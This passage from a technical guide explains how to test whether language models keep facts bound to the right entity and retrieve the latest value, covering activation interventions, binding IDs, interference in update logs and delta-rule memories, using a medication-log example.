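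The right text-only baseline depends on what the tester wants to know. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a decoder can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. An auditor looking for knowledge that the model added to its input should therefore compare the decoder with a model that reads the full text, as Li and colleagues did. But if the tester wants to know whether the state kept Ana's dose, the decoder can legitimately reconstruct the log, and the baseline should be a model that reads the log with Ana's dose blanked out. This baseline shows how often the dose can be inferred from the rest of the log.

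### Why recovery doesn't prove use

Exact inversion shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. SipIt may run the model a million times to recover 20 tokens, checking each guess against the observed state. The model cannot run this search when it answers. Its remaining layers apply a fixed set of operations to the state, which may never extract the dose.

The model is then like the eavesdropper in the earlier cipher example, who has the message but can't decrypt it. SipIt should work even on an untrained network, because the injectivity theorem covers random starting weights, even though such a network can't answer questions about its input.

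Trained inverters are more comparable to the original model's remaining layers because they don't need to rerun the model for every guess. But an inverter with billions of weights may still perform calculations that those layers don't.

To test whether the model uses the information, a tester has to change the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, the autoencoder's description mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only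 about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

Adding "mouse" to the description might have made that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the model was using the information in the description.

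For the medication assistant, a tester could change Ana's dose in the description from 500 mg to 250 mg and apply the difference in the same way. If the assistant uses that information, its answer about Ana should change to 250 mg while its answer about Ben stays the same.

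## Testing whether attributes stay attached to the right object

A neural network that answers questions about a medication log can represent every name and dose and still tell a nurse that Ana is due Ben's dose. Decoding the names and doses from the network's activations won't reveal this error. The tester has to find what links a name to its dose, change that link, and check that the answer changes to match.

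### Swapping activations between two texts

The main tool is the interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, applied it to texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by the same kind of statement about Bob and Thailand. To find out what the activations at "France" do, a tester takes four steps:

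1. **Run the original text.** Save the activations at every layer and token.
2. **Run a second text of the same form.** An example is "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy. Dan lives in the capital city of Peru."
3. **Replace one item.** Put the activations from "Italy" where those from "France" were. Keep all the other activations from the original text, including those at later words, so that any effect comes from this one place.
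4. **Ask about both people.** Compare the answers with Paris for Alice and Bangkok for Bob.

If neither Alice's nor Bob's answer changes, the model doesn't use the activations at "France" to answer. If Alice's city becomes Rome and Bob's stays the same, those activations hold Alice's country and nothing about Bob's. If Bob's answer changes too, the two pairs share information.

In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, Feng and Steinhardt found that replacing one country changed the answer for the name paired with it but not for the other name. When they also replaced the name, the model linked the new name to the new country, and a question about the old name produced roughly equal probabilities for all the cities. They call this property *factorizability*.

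Factorizability doesn't reveal how the model matches names to countries. It might pick the country that comes soon after the name. To check, Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encodings so that attention was computed as if the two names had swapped places. The answers barely changed. Swapping the countries in the same way also had little effect, except that a country moved later in the text became slightly more probable, whichever name was asked about. They call this insensitivity to order *position independence*.

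### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt's explanation is that the model tags both members of a pair with the same *binding ID*, then answers by finding the country whose tag matches the name's. They propose that the tag is a vector added to the content:

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

Here $\Gamma$ stands for the activations at a country, $f(a)$ represents the country $a$, and $b(k)$ is the tag for pair number $k$. Names have their own tags of the same form.

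The equation suggests a way to isolate the tags. Across many texts, take the average activations at the second country and subtract the average at the first. The countries themselves average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the tags, so that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text:

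| Change to the activations | Questions about the first name | Questions about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence because the second swap cancels the first, as expected if both edits act on matching tags. If the edits merely damaged the activations, making two would do more harm than making one.

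Tags can also be too close together. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly identical tags, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Tags that were far apart worked reliably, even when they were new combinations of existing tags. Reliable binding therefore requires enough distance between the tags, which is separate from the distance between the names or the countries.

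The tags partly carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where chance is 33%, the model scored 88% with tags estimated from the same task and 71% to 87% with tags from three other tasks. With tags from short biographies, whose attributes were several tokens long, it scored 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so a tester can't assume that a result about capitals applies to medication logs.

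### Tags that follow the order of the text

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, investigated what determines the tag. Each text listed the contents of seven boxes, starting for example with coffee in Box Z and then a stone in Box M, followed by a question about one of them. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations at the box names. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations' positions along one direction followed the order of the boxes in the text.

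Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction made the model answer with the contents of later boxes. In one example, six equal steps should have produced stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model repeated "map" instead of giving "coat", but got the other five right. According to Dai and colleagues, such errors occur because each position in the order covers a range along the direction, so a fixed step can fall short of the next range or jump over it.

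This fits with position independence. The model assigns tags based on the order of the text as it reads, then later matches tags to each other without needing the words' positions.

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) found a similar code at the end of the question. Using lists of four facts, such as who eats what, Zhou measured how the last-token state changed when the question moved from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average to the state for a new list, with new names and foods, made the model answer with the fact at the corresponding place in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors almost never worked. A change taken from the new list itself worked at least 92% of the time in all three models, so the lower figures for Gemma and Llama mean that their codes vary more across lists.

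The code depends on the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When a question was about someone in Carol's position, the model's state was closer to the code for the second fact in at least 96% of cases.

In lists of up to eight facts, the codes for later facts were closer together. Zhou treats the noise in the state as random, with size $\sigma$ in every direction, and assumes that the model retrieves the fact with the nearest code. If the nearest competing code is a distance $d$ away, then

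$$P(\text{wrong fact}) \ge \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. With $d = 4\sigma$, at least 2.3% of lookups fail. With $d = 2\sigma$, at least 16% do. The measurements agreed with this picture, since a code's distance from its nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variation in how well the added vector reached each fact.

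### Three ways to retrieve a pair

A model that relied only on order would do badly in long lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models combine three kinds of retrieval:

- **Positional.** The model looks up a place in the list, such as "second".
- **Lexical.** The model looks up the word in the question. To answer "What does Ann love?", it finds the food stored with "Ann".
- **Reflexive.** The model uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer.

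The reflexive kind is needed because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so a search for "tea" can't find a match at "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model first retrieves a pointer to "Tim" from a later position and then follows it.

In an ordinary test, all three lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of texts that make them disagree:

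| | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

The tester runs the counterfactual text and copies its last-token state into the run on the original, at the last layer before retrieval starts. The model then finishes the original run, and its answer depends on what the copied state contained:

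- If it contained the place "second", the answer is "jam", from the original's second pair.
- If it contained the word "Ann", the answer is "ale", which Ann loves in the original.
- If it contained a pointer to "pie", the answer is "pie".
- If it had no effect, the answer is still "tea".

An answer of "pie" is ambiguous because the copied state might already contain the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", a word absent from the original text. The model didn't answer "cod", which suggests that the copied state held a pointer whose target was missing from that text. Copying the state one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could output a food that the text didn't mention.

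The study covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. Positional retrieval is least reliable in the middle of a list, where it explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour when there were 20 groups. In those middle groups, lexical retrieval contributed most when the answer was the last item in its group, and reflexive retrieval when it was the first. Many other answers fitted none of the three predictions but came from groups near the position encoded in the copied state.

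Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The copied place, word and pointer lead to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$ with width $\sigma$. The other two terms boost one group each, because a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The width $\sigma$ and the weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ all vary with the place in the list.

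The 95% agreement reported in the paper is a similarity score of 0.95 between the probabilities from this formula and those from the model, where 1 means identical. A formula that put all its probability on the positional answer scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all 20 groups as equally likely. These scores come from Gemma 2 2B on one task. Each set of model probabilities was an average over 150 interventions, so the formula reproduces the typical pattern of answers but does not necessarily predict 95% of individual answers.

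Text between the pairs also weakens binding. With 10,000 tokens of filler spread through the list, the positional signal nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Lexical retrieval also declined. A test that uses only compact lists may therefore overestimate how well a model will do on long documents.

### How architecture changes the mix

All nine of those models encode position by rotating queries and keys in every layer. Many newer models vary the encoding between layers or omit it from some. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the test on 22 models and 29 tasks, and divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. This ratio was at least 0.59 in the 13 models with a uniform encoding and at most 0.53 in the other nine, whose encoding varies. Positional retrieval accounted for 65% of the classified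 answers in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma 4 2B.

These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models that differed only in their attention and position encoding. Limiting some layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the ratio. Also removing the position encoding from the remaining layers cut the ratio from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of a linear probe for an item's place in the list fell from 95% to 83%, while that of a probe for the word paired with the item stayed at 99%.

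The model without position encoding in those layers was much better at returning every value that a question asked for (81% against 35% on one task), but worse at choosing one record among four whose four-word labels shared two words (57% against 85%). A developer who changes the architecture therefore can't assume that a gain on an overall long-text score means the model is also better at telling similar-looking records apart.

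Training data can have a similar effect. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while those also trained on images matched content instead.

### Binding errors in images

Models that take both images and text face the same problem in distinguishing a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) connected the models' mistakes to a classic finding about human vision. People find a green circle among red circles immediately, however many there are. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts takes longer as the number of objects grows, because only the combination of colour and shape identifies the target. If people have to answer too fast to check the objects one by one, they sometimes report combinations that aren't there.

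Four leading models of 2024 followed the same pattern. They were always right when colour alone identified the target, with up to 50 distractors. When the target was defined by a combination of features, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The models could therefore handle crowded images, and their difficulty came from objects sharing features.

To measure this difficulty, Campbell and colleagues counted *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could wrongly report a yellow X. When the models described whole scenes, they made the most errors on the scenes with the most triplets.

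Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause in the representations. A *compositional* code represents an object by combining a part for its colour with a part for its shape, so objects that share a feature have similar vectors. A *conjunctive* code has a separate vector for every combination. In the ideal case, the similarities look like this:

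| Objects compared | Compositional code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Red L and red L | 1 | 1 |
| Red L and red T | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red L and green T | 0 | 0 |

A compositional code easily represents new combinations, but it lets a red T partly match a search for a red L. A conjunctive code avoids this interference but needs a new vector for each combination.

Haputhanthri and colleagues used four colours and four shapes to compare the similarities in Qwen2.5-VL with both ideals. The correlation was 0.93 for the compositional ideal and 0.63 for the conjunctive one. The values in the table give a correlation of 0.63 between the ideals themselves across the full grid of 16 by 16 combinations. A purely compositional code would therefore also correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive ideal, so this result is not evidence for a partly conjunctive code. As with any similarity analysis, a weaker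 conjunctive signal could still go unnoticed.

The model's attention errors fit the compositional explanation. When the model searched for a target, it attended more to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither.

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) traced how the related model Qwen2-VL binds features to objects. The model first computes an object's location, then uses it to retrieve the object's colour and shape. Location plays the role that order plays in text. For images of four objects, the researchers swapped the location part of two objects' keys, and the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

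This location code was weaker when objects shared features. In grids of 16 objects, the model correctly named the item missing from a description 79% of the time when the objects had mostly distinct features and 59% of the time when they shared features. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the state at the end of the prompt with an average state for the same location from the easier images. Accuracy rose to 70%, which recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Since the replacement indicated the right location, some of the remaining errors probably arose later, when the model retrieved the features. The average may also have been too crude a substitute.

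People avoid attaching attributes to the wrong object by attending to one object at a time, and models can learn something similar. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, and another to answer directly. Both learned to detect a single target almost perfectly. Only the version that wrote down the objects first still worked when the image contained several targets, although extra targets should make detection easier. It also attended more to the target and less to distractors.

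The pointing version also did better at counting. After training on at most 10 objects, it could count 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy dropped to zero. This is weaker evidence about binding, because the direct version had never been trained to give an answer above 10. On photographs, both versions had trouble even with counts in the range they were trained on. Pointing also requires training examples with coordinates, which Haputhanthri and colleagues consider impractical for a broad range of tasks.

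A linear probe could underestimate binding in models that compress a whole image into one summary vector. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) found that this vector encodes less than half of the binding information in scenes with several objects. Most of what it does encode is quadratic, meaning that it depends on products of pairs of numbers, which a linear probe can't compute.

### How binding arises in training

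Nobody programs these mechanisms into a model, so they must come from the architecture, the training data or both. To separate the two influences, Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). In their main task, the network is given three tokens that follow a rule and must complete a second set by the same rule. For example, the answer to "dog cat dog, sun pen" is "sun" because the rule is ABA, and the answer to "dog cat cat, sun pen" is "pen" because the rule is ABB.

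They averaged the activations at the third token for each rule and used the difference to replace one rule with the other. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the other rule's answer. A high rate means that the network uses a code for the rule that works for any tokens. The rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What varied | Least varied data | Most varied data |
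|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Tokens that always had the same role | Near 0% if all did | 98% if none did |

The low flip rate with 200 examples is unsurprising, because those networks had only memorised their training data. The result for 100 tokens is more important for testing, because those networks reached 95% accuracy on new prompts with a flip rate of only 5%, so they had found another solution that worked. When Li and Webb trained such networks with every token tied to one role and then reversed the roles, the networks failed, a weakness that an ordinary test set would have missed.

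Changing the architecture had much less effect. Li and Webb gave each position its own feed-forward weights, made queries, keys and values share one matrix, or replaced the comparison of queries and keys with a small learned network. The flip rate stayed at 100% with either of the first two changes and was about 90% with the third. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach top accuracy.

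A second task tested binding directly. For example, the correct answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The flip rate for the binding ID was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when every token always had the same role in training. A multilayer perceptron again matched the transformer.

A network can therefore learn to bind attributes to objects without a dedicated binding stage, such as the one the hippocampus may provide or those built into vector symbolic systems. Having attention doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to bind, either. A tester can't tell from the design whether a network binds correctly, and so has to test each trained model.

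These small tasks don't show how networks handle harder cases. Li and Webb's binding prompts contain two pairs and always have the same length. Their multilayer perceptron receives all the tokens at once in fixed slots, so its success is little evidence that a network could handle 20 pairs spread through a long document. The intervention is also less precise in that network, because it changes the entire hidden vector instead of the activations at one token. It shows that the network uses a general code for the rule, but not where the code is or how the network applies it. Large models also train on mixed data for much longer, and Li and Webb found that networks with small vocabularies sometimes developed the general code long after they had become accurate.

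### A test set for binding

For the medication assistant, a binding test needs logs that vary in four ways:

| Variation | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Role swaps** | Ana and Ben exchange doses | The model knows the doses but not whose they are |
| **Shared features** | Ana and Ben each take aspirin and warfarin, at four different doses | The model uses only the patient or only the drug |
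| **Position** | The same entry comes first, in the middle or last | The model loses track of the place in the list |
| **Number of entries** | 4, 8, 16 or 32 | Binding fails as the list grows |

The tester should score a role swap as correct only if the model answers both versions correctly. Guessing between the two doses then succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. The log with shared features is like the search for a green L because one feature isn't enough to find the answer. The log lists two doses for Ben and two for warfarin, so the model has to use both the patient and the drug.

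The variations should be tested in combination, since a model may handle shared drugs in a short list and middle entries in a simple one but fail when both occur together. Four list lengths, three positions and two levels of sharing make 24 combinations, so 300 independent role swaps for each require 7,200 pairs of logs. If none fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for a given combination is below about 1%, or that the rates for all 24 are below about 2.1%. Adding filler to the shorter logs keeps all the logs the same length in tokens, which separates the effect of more entries from the effect of more text.

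Some logs should also use words in unfamiliar roles, as Li and Webb's reversed test did. For example, a patient named April could be due a dose in May while a patient named May is due one in April. For images, the tester can keep the number of objects fixed and vary the number of feature triplets.

Some wrong answers have causes other than binding errors. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) defines binding as recognising both the individual concepts in a scene and their combinations, so the test should include questions about single items, such as whether anyone takes warfarin. If the model gets those wrong, the problem is something other than binding. If it gets them right, the wrong doses can help identify the cause. A dose from a neighbouring entry suggests that the model represents position imprecisely, while giving Ana's warfarin dose when asked for Ben's suggests interference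 from the shared drug.

A tester with access to the activations can check these guesses by building pairs of logs, like the one with ale, jam, pie and tea, in which position, name and pointer each lead to a different dose. The model should answer questions about both logs correctly before any intervention. The tester should then repeat the intervention at the start, middle and end of the list, and add random vectors of the same length as a control. If the answers follow the position at both ends but scatter across neighbouring entries in the middle, the log needs fewer entries per question or a more distinctive label on each entry.

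## Testing retrieval when many similar items compete

In the binding tests, each question matched a single entry. A real medication log may record twenty changes to Ana's dose, and every earlier entry stays in the text. All twenty entries match the question "What is Ana's dose?", so the assistant has to choose among them by their order.

Psychologists use the term *proactive interference* for earlier material disrupting memory for later material, and *retroactive interference* for the reverse. Suppose Ana's dose goes from 5 mg to 10 mg to 20 mg. An assistant that gives 5 mg as her current dose shows proactive interference, and one that gives 20 mg as her first dose shows retroactive interference.

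### Repeated updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard memory experiment for language models. They used 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "tools", and gave each one a series of 3 to 400 values. The updates came in random order, except that no label changed twice in a row. At the end, the model had to list the latest value of every label.

Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled, and many models ended with accuracy near zero. When the updates followed a fixed sequence instead of a random one, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then collapsed. The same model may therefore decline gradually or fail suddenly depending on the arrangement, and a tester who tries only one may miss the other pattern. Telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped.

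More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the text fixed and varied only how many of the 46 labels the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two labels, but its accuracy fell below 5% with all 46. Text length and the number of competing entries can't explain this drop, because both stayed the same. The experiment mainly measures how many answers a model can give at once.

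Guo and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of competition more cleanly by asking about one variable and padding the text with unrelated lines. In 320-line texts, several models with about 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o from 2024, made errors when the variable had 64 old values but answered every question correctly when it had none.

### First value or latest value

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave models the same sequences but asked for either the first or the latest value of each label. They compared 39 models on 46 labels, with 3 to 300 values per label. Average accuracy on first values was 94% with 3 values, 96% with 50, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Average accuracy on latest values fell from 94% to 3%.

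All 39 models had a better summary score on first values than on latest values, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments. When models got the latest value wrong, 56% of the errors were older values of the same label, and in another 42.5% the model gave no value. Only 0.2% were values that appeared nowhere in the text. Wang and Sun, however, found that invented values became common under heavy load. The difference could come from the choice of models or the scoring rules.

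Chattaraj and Raj suggest that models return early values because every later token can attend to them, which gives them more influence. They didn't measure attention, and other results fit this explanation poorly. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, all seven of GPT-4o's wrong answers were one of the two most recent old values rather than the first. In dialogues about preferences where an old value was mentioned again later, that value made up at least 94.5% of the old-value answers from a Qwen and a Llama model. Which value a model returns depends on the text, so a test should record where each wrong answer came from.

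### Problems in the results table

Several of Chattaraj and Raj's figures are hard to explain by interference. When recalling first values, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0% with 3 values per label and 76% with 300, while the smaller 1B model fell from 74% to 2%. Extra competitors shouldn't make the task easier, so the 3B model's 0% in the easiest condition is more likely to come from a fault in the prompt or in the program that read the answers.

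The summary scores also look unreliable. Each is the area under a curve of accuracy against $\log_{10}(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of values per label. With straight lines between the tested points, a perfect model scores 187.7. GPT-5 and o1 both have 186.4 for first values, although GPT-5 scored 38% at the heaviest load and o1 scored 100%. GPT-5's drop at the last step alone should cost it

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 38)\left(\log_{10} 301 - \log_{10} 201\right) \approx 5.4$$

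Its score therefore can't be above about 182. Five models from three companies also share a first-value score of exactly 162.5.

For latest values, o1 and o4-mini both have an area of 22.0, which is what a model would get if it answered everything correctly with 3 values per label and nothing correctly with 10 or more. Since o1 could still list the first values perfectly with 300 values per label, such an abrupt failure may have a technical cause, such as reaching the output limit while tracing the updates. Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of their analysis of model size because most of those tests took too long to finish. The models' full outputs therefore need to be checked before concluding that reasoning models are especially bad at finding latest values.

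Three choices in the method could distort the curves as well:

- **Excluded sessions.** Chattaraj and Raj dropped any session in which they could extract answers for fewer than half the labels. Suppose a model gives no usable answers in four sessions out of ten and scores 80% in the rest. Its reported accuracy would be 80%, but a user would get 48%.
- **Context limits.** With 46 labels and 300 values each, the text contains 13,800 pairs. At four tokens per pair, that is about 55,000 tokens, while some of the tested models accept only 8,000. Cutting off the start of the text removes the first values, and cutting off the end removes the latest ones.
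- **Model size.** The paper reports that larger models remember first values better but not latest values. However, the sizes of closed models are estimates, and the list gives GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters. Wang and Sun, who analysed only open models, found that larger ones did remember latest values better.

These problems make the ranking of individual models unreliable. The overall decline is more believable because Wang and Sun found it independently, and Guo and colleagues found the same kind of error with length held constant.

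### Results on newer models

Stronger models have largely solved the simplest version of the task. Guo and colleagues gave models 36 prompts in which one variable had 256 old values. GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of the prompts, even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. GPT-5 did much worse in Chattaraj and Raj's test, probably because it had to track and report 46 labels instead of one.

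GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often failed on the warehouse and software-release logs described at the start, which are a harder test because each operation depends on earlier ones. In a variant where some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them, Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the log stated each effect where it happened. The sample is too small to show how much the delay matters. On 24 purchasing and scheduling problems whose constraints changed, four reasoning models chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts.

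The strongest of these models therefore make errors mainly when they have to work out the current state from a long chain of changes, which requires calculation as well as retrieval. A tester who wants to measure retrieval alone should state each new value in full.

### Why an old value wins

The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in Guo and colleagues' study usually still encoded the current value when they answered with an old one. A linear probe of the final layer gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. With shuffled labels, the probability was between 3% and 6%.

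In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers. To test whether this competition caused the errors, Guo and colleagues made a successful version of each failed prompt by renaming the variable in its earlier assignments. Copying the old values' keys from the successful run into the failed one closed 49% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model preferred the current value. Copying the current value's key instead weakened this preference, so the problem was in the old values' keys.

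As in the earlier softmax example, many weak competitors can together take most of the attention. If the current entry gets ten times as much attention as each old one, it receives half the total with 10 old entries and 14% with 64.

The text that follows an update also affects retrieval. In a small model, Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues repaired the key of the latest update, which corrected 93% of failures when the question came immediately afterward, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of an old value, came first. If the question always comes straight after the last update, the test will miss these failures.

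### Models with a fixed-size state

Attention keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Networks such as Mamba and DeltaNet instead compress the text into a fixed-size state and update it at every token. This saves memory, but all the items are stored in the same numbers, so storing one can change what the network returns for another.

The simplest update adds the product of each new key and value to a matrix, as in the key-value memory described earlier. Park, Kim and Park (2026), in *Q-Delta*, explain that addition alone can't revise or remove old content, so collisions between keys get worse as the text grows. The delta rule instead writes only a correction, the new value $v$ minus what the matrix $M$ already returns for the key $k$:

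$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \beta\, k^{\top}(v - kM)$$

The write strength $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta = 1$ and $k$ has length 1, querying the new matrix with $k$ returns exactly $v$. For another key $k'$ of length 1 whose cosine with $k$ is 0.3, the result is

$$k' M_{\text{new}} = k'M + (k' \cdot k)(v - kM) = k'M + 0.3\,(v - kM)$$

Writing to one key therefore shifts what the other returns by 0.3 times the correction. For example, let the keys for Ana and Anna have a cosine of 0.3, and let each value be a dose in milligrams:

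| Write | Correction | Dose returned for Ana | Dose returned for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Anna gets 20 | 17 | 15.1 | 20 |
| Anna changes to 30 | 10 | 18.1 | 30 |

Ana's dose never changed, but the memory now returns 18.1 mg instead of 10. It returns Anna's latest dose exactly but no longer holds her first. A delta-rule memory at full strength thus preserves the latest write and distorts or erases earlier ones, the opposite of what Chattaraj and Raj report for transformers.

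Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the matrix by a number below 1 at each token, so old content fades. If that number is 0.99, 37% of the old content remains after 100 tokens.

A small state can hold many items if training goes well. Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, trained a variant of DeltaNet with two 64-by-64 matrices to store 32 new key-value pairs from each text. Part of each key was a fixed random vector, which helps keep the keys distinct. The network picked the right value out of the 32 in the text 99.95% of the time, and it did almost as well when filler extended the text to 1,798 tokens. Clearing the first matrix before the question cut accuracy to 3.4% or less, where chance is 3.1%, so the answers depended on that matrix.

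Larson notes that the filler tests only how long the memory lasts, because it adds no competing pairs. The network failed with 48 pairs, but that version had a quarter of the training, so the failure doesn't show that the memory was full. A transformer stored a key and value for every token but still failed to learn even the 32-pair task in all eleven configurations tried, so poor training can produce the same failure as a lack of memory.

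### Load, distance and training

Boesch and Wee tried to separate these causes in very small networks with a state of 1,024 numbers. They first increased the number of pairs. The table shows average accuracy over three *seeds*, which are training runs with different random starting points:

| Network | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution | 100% | 100% | 99% |
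| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 97% | 45% |
| Mamba-2 (reference version) | 100% | 76% | 64% |

The *short convolution* mixes each token with the three before it and adds nothing to the stored state. In a larger set of runs, it raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy with 32 pairs from 52% to 98%. A better learning rate alone raised accuracy to 87%. A comparison of architectures can therefore mislead unless the tester gives each one the same extra parts and tunes each one's training separately.

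The decline with load was gradual, as you would expect from limited capacity. But when Boesch and Wee put four pairs at the start of a text, followed by distractors and a question about one pair, three kinds of fixed-state network scored between 1.4% and 2.3% in all 45 runs. Chance was 1.9%. One of these networks had remembered 32 pairs almost perfectly in the first test. A two-layer transformer answered every question correctly.

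Accuracy was at chance for texts of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. If the stored pairs had faded, the shortest text should have been easier. Boesch and Wee then kept the architecture and changed only the training, varying the gap between the pairs and the question from zero to the full length. This *curriculum* raised accuracy at the full length from 2.1% to 100% in the best runs. It worked for 7 of 10 seeds, while training with more questions but a fixed gap worked for 1 of 10.

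Limited capacity can't explain a failure that training fixes without enlarging the state. Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to interference, because the network had never learned to keep the pairs and ignore the distractors. But training could also improve a network that stored the pairs and never learned to retrieve them, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that distractors overwrote the pairs. Probing the state before and after the distractors would help distinguish these explanations.

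Longer texts needed a more careful curriculum. At 512 tokens, training failed for all six seeds when the gap was lengthened on a fixed schedule, but worked for all six when the gap was lengthened only while accuracy stayed high. A similar method also worked in companion experiments on converted language models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. However, every model that learned the task fell to chance accuracy on tokens outside the range used in training, which is another reason to test on new names and values.

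### Similar labels and similar values

Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Delta Memory*, tested how much the choice of labels matters. Their network applies the delta rule to a large table of memory slots. Each token writes to only 64 slots per head, so two items can interfere when they share slots. They gave three 8-billion-parameter models 200 pairs and changed only the type of label:

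| Label | Sparse Delta Memory | Gated DeltaNet | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 30% | 2% | 95% |
| Words | 19% | 8% | 90% |
| Numbers | 7% | 6% | 99% |
| Long random identifiers | 3% | 3% | 99% |

Cabannes and colleagues attribute the tenfold difference in the first column to similar labels colliding in the same slots. The other columns don't show this pattern, so the effect depends on the model. The labels also differ in length, since an identifier takes many tokens and a letter takes one, so a cleaner test would compare similar and dissimilar labels with the same number of tokens.

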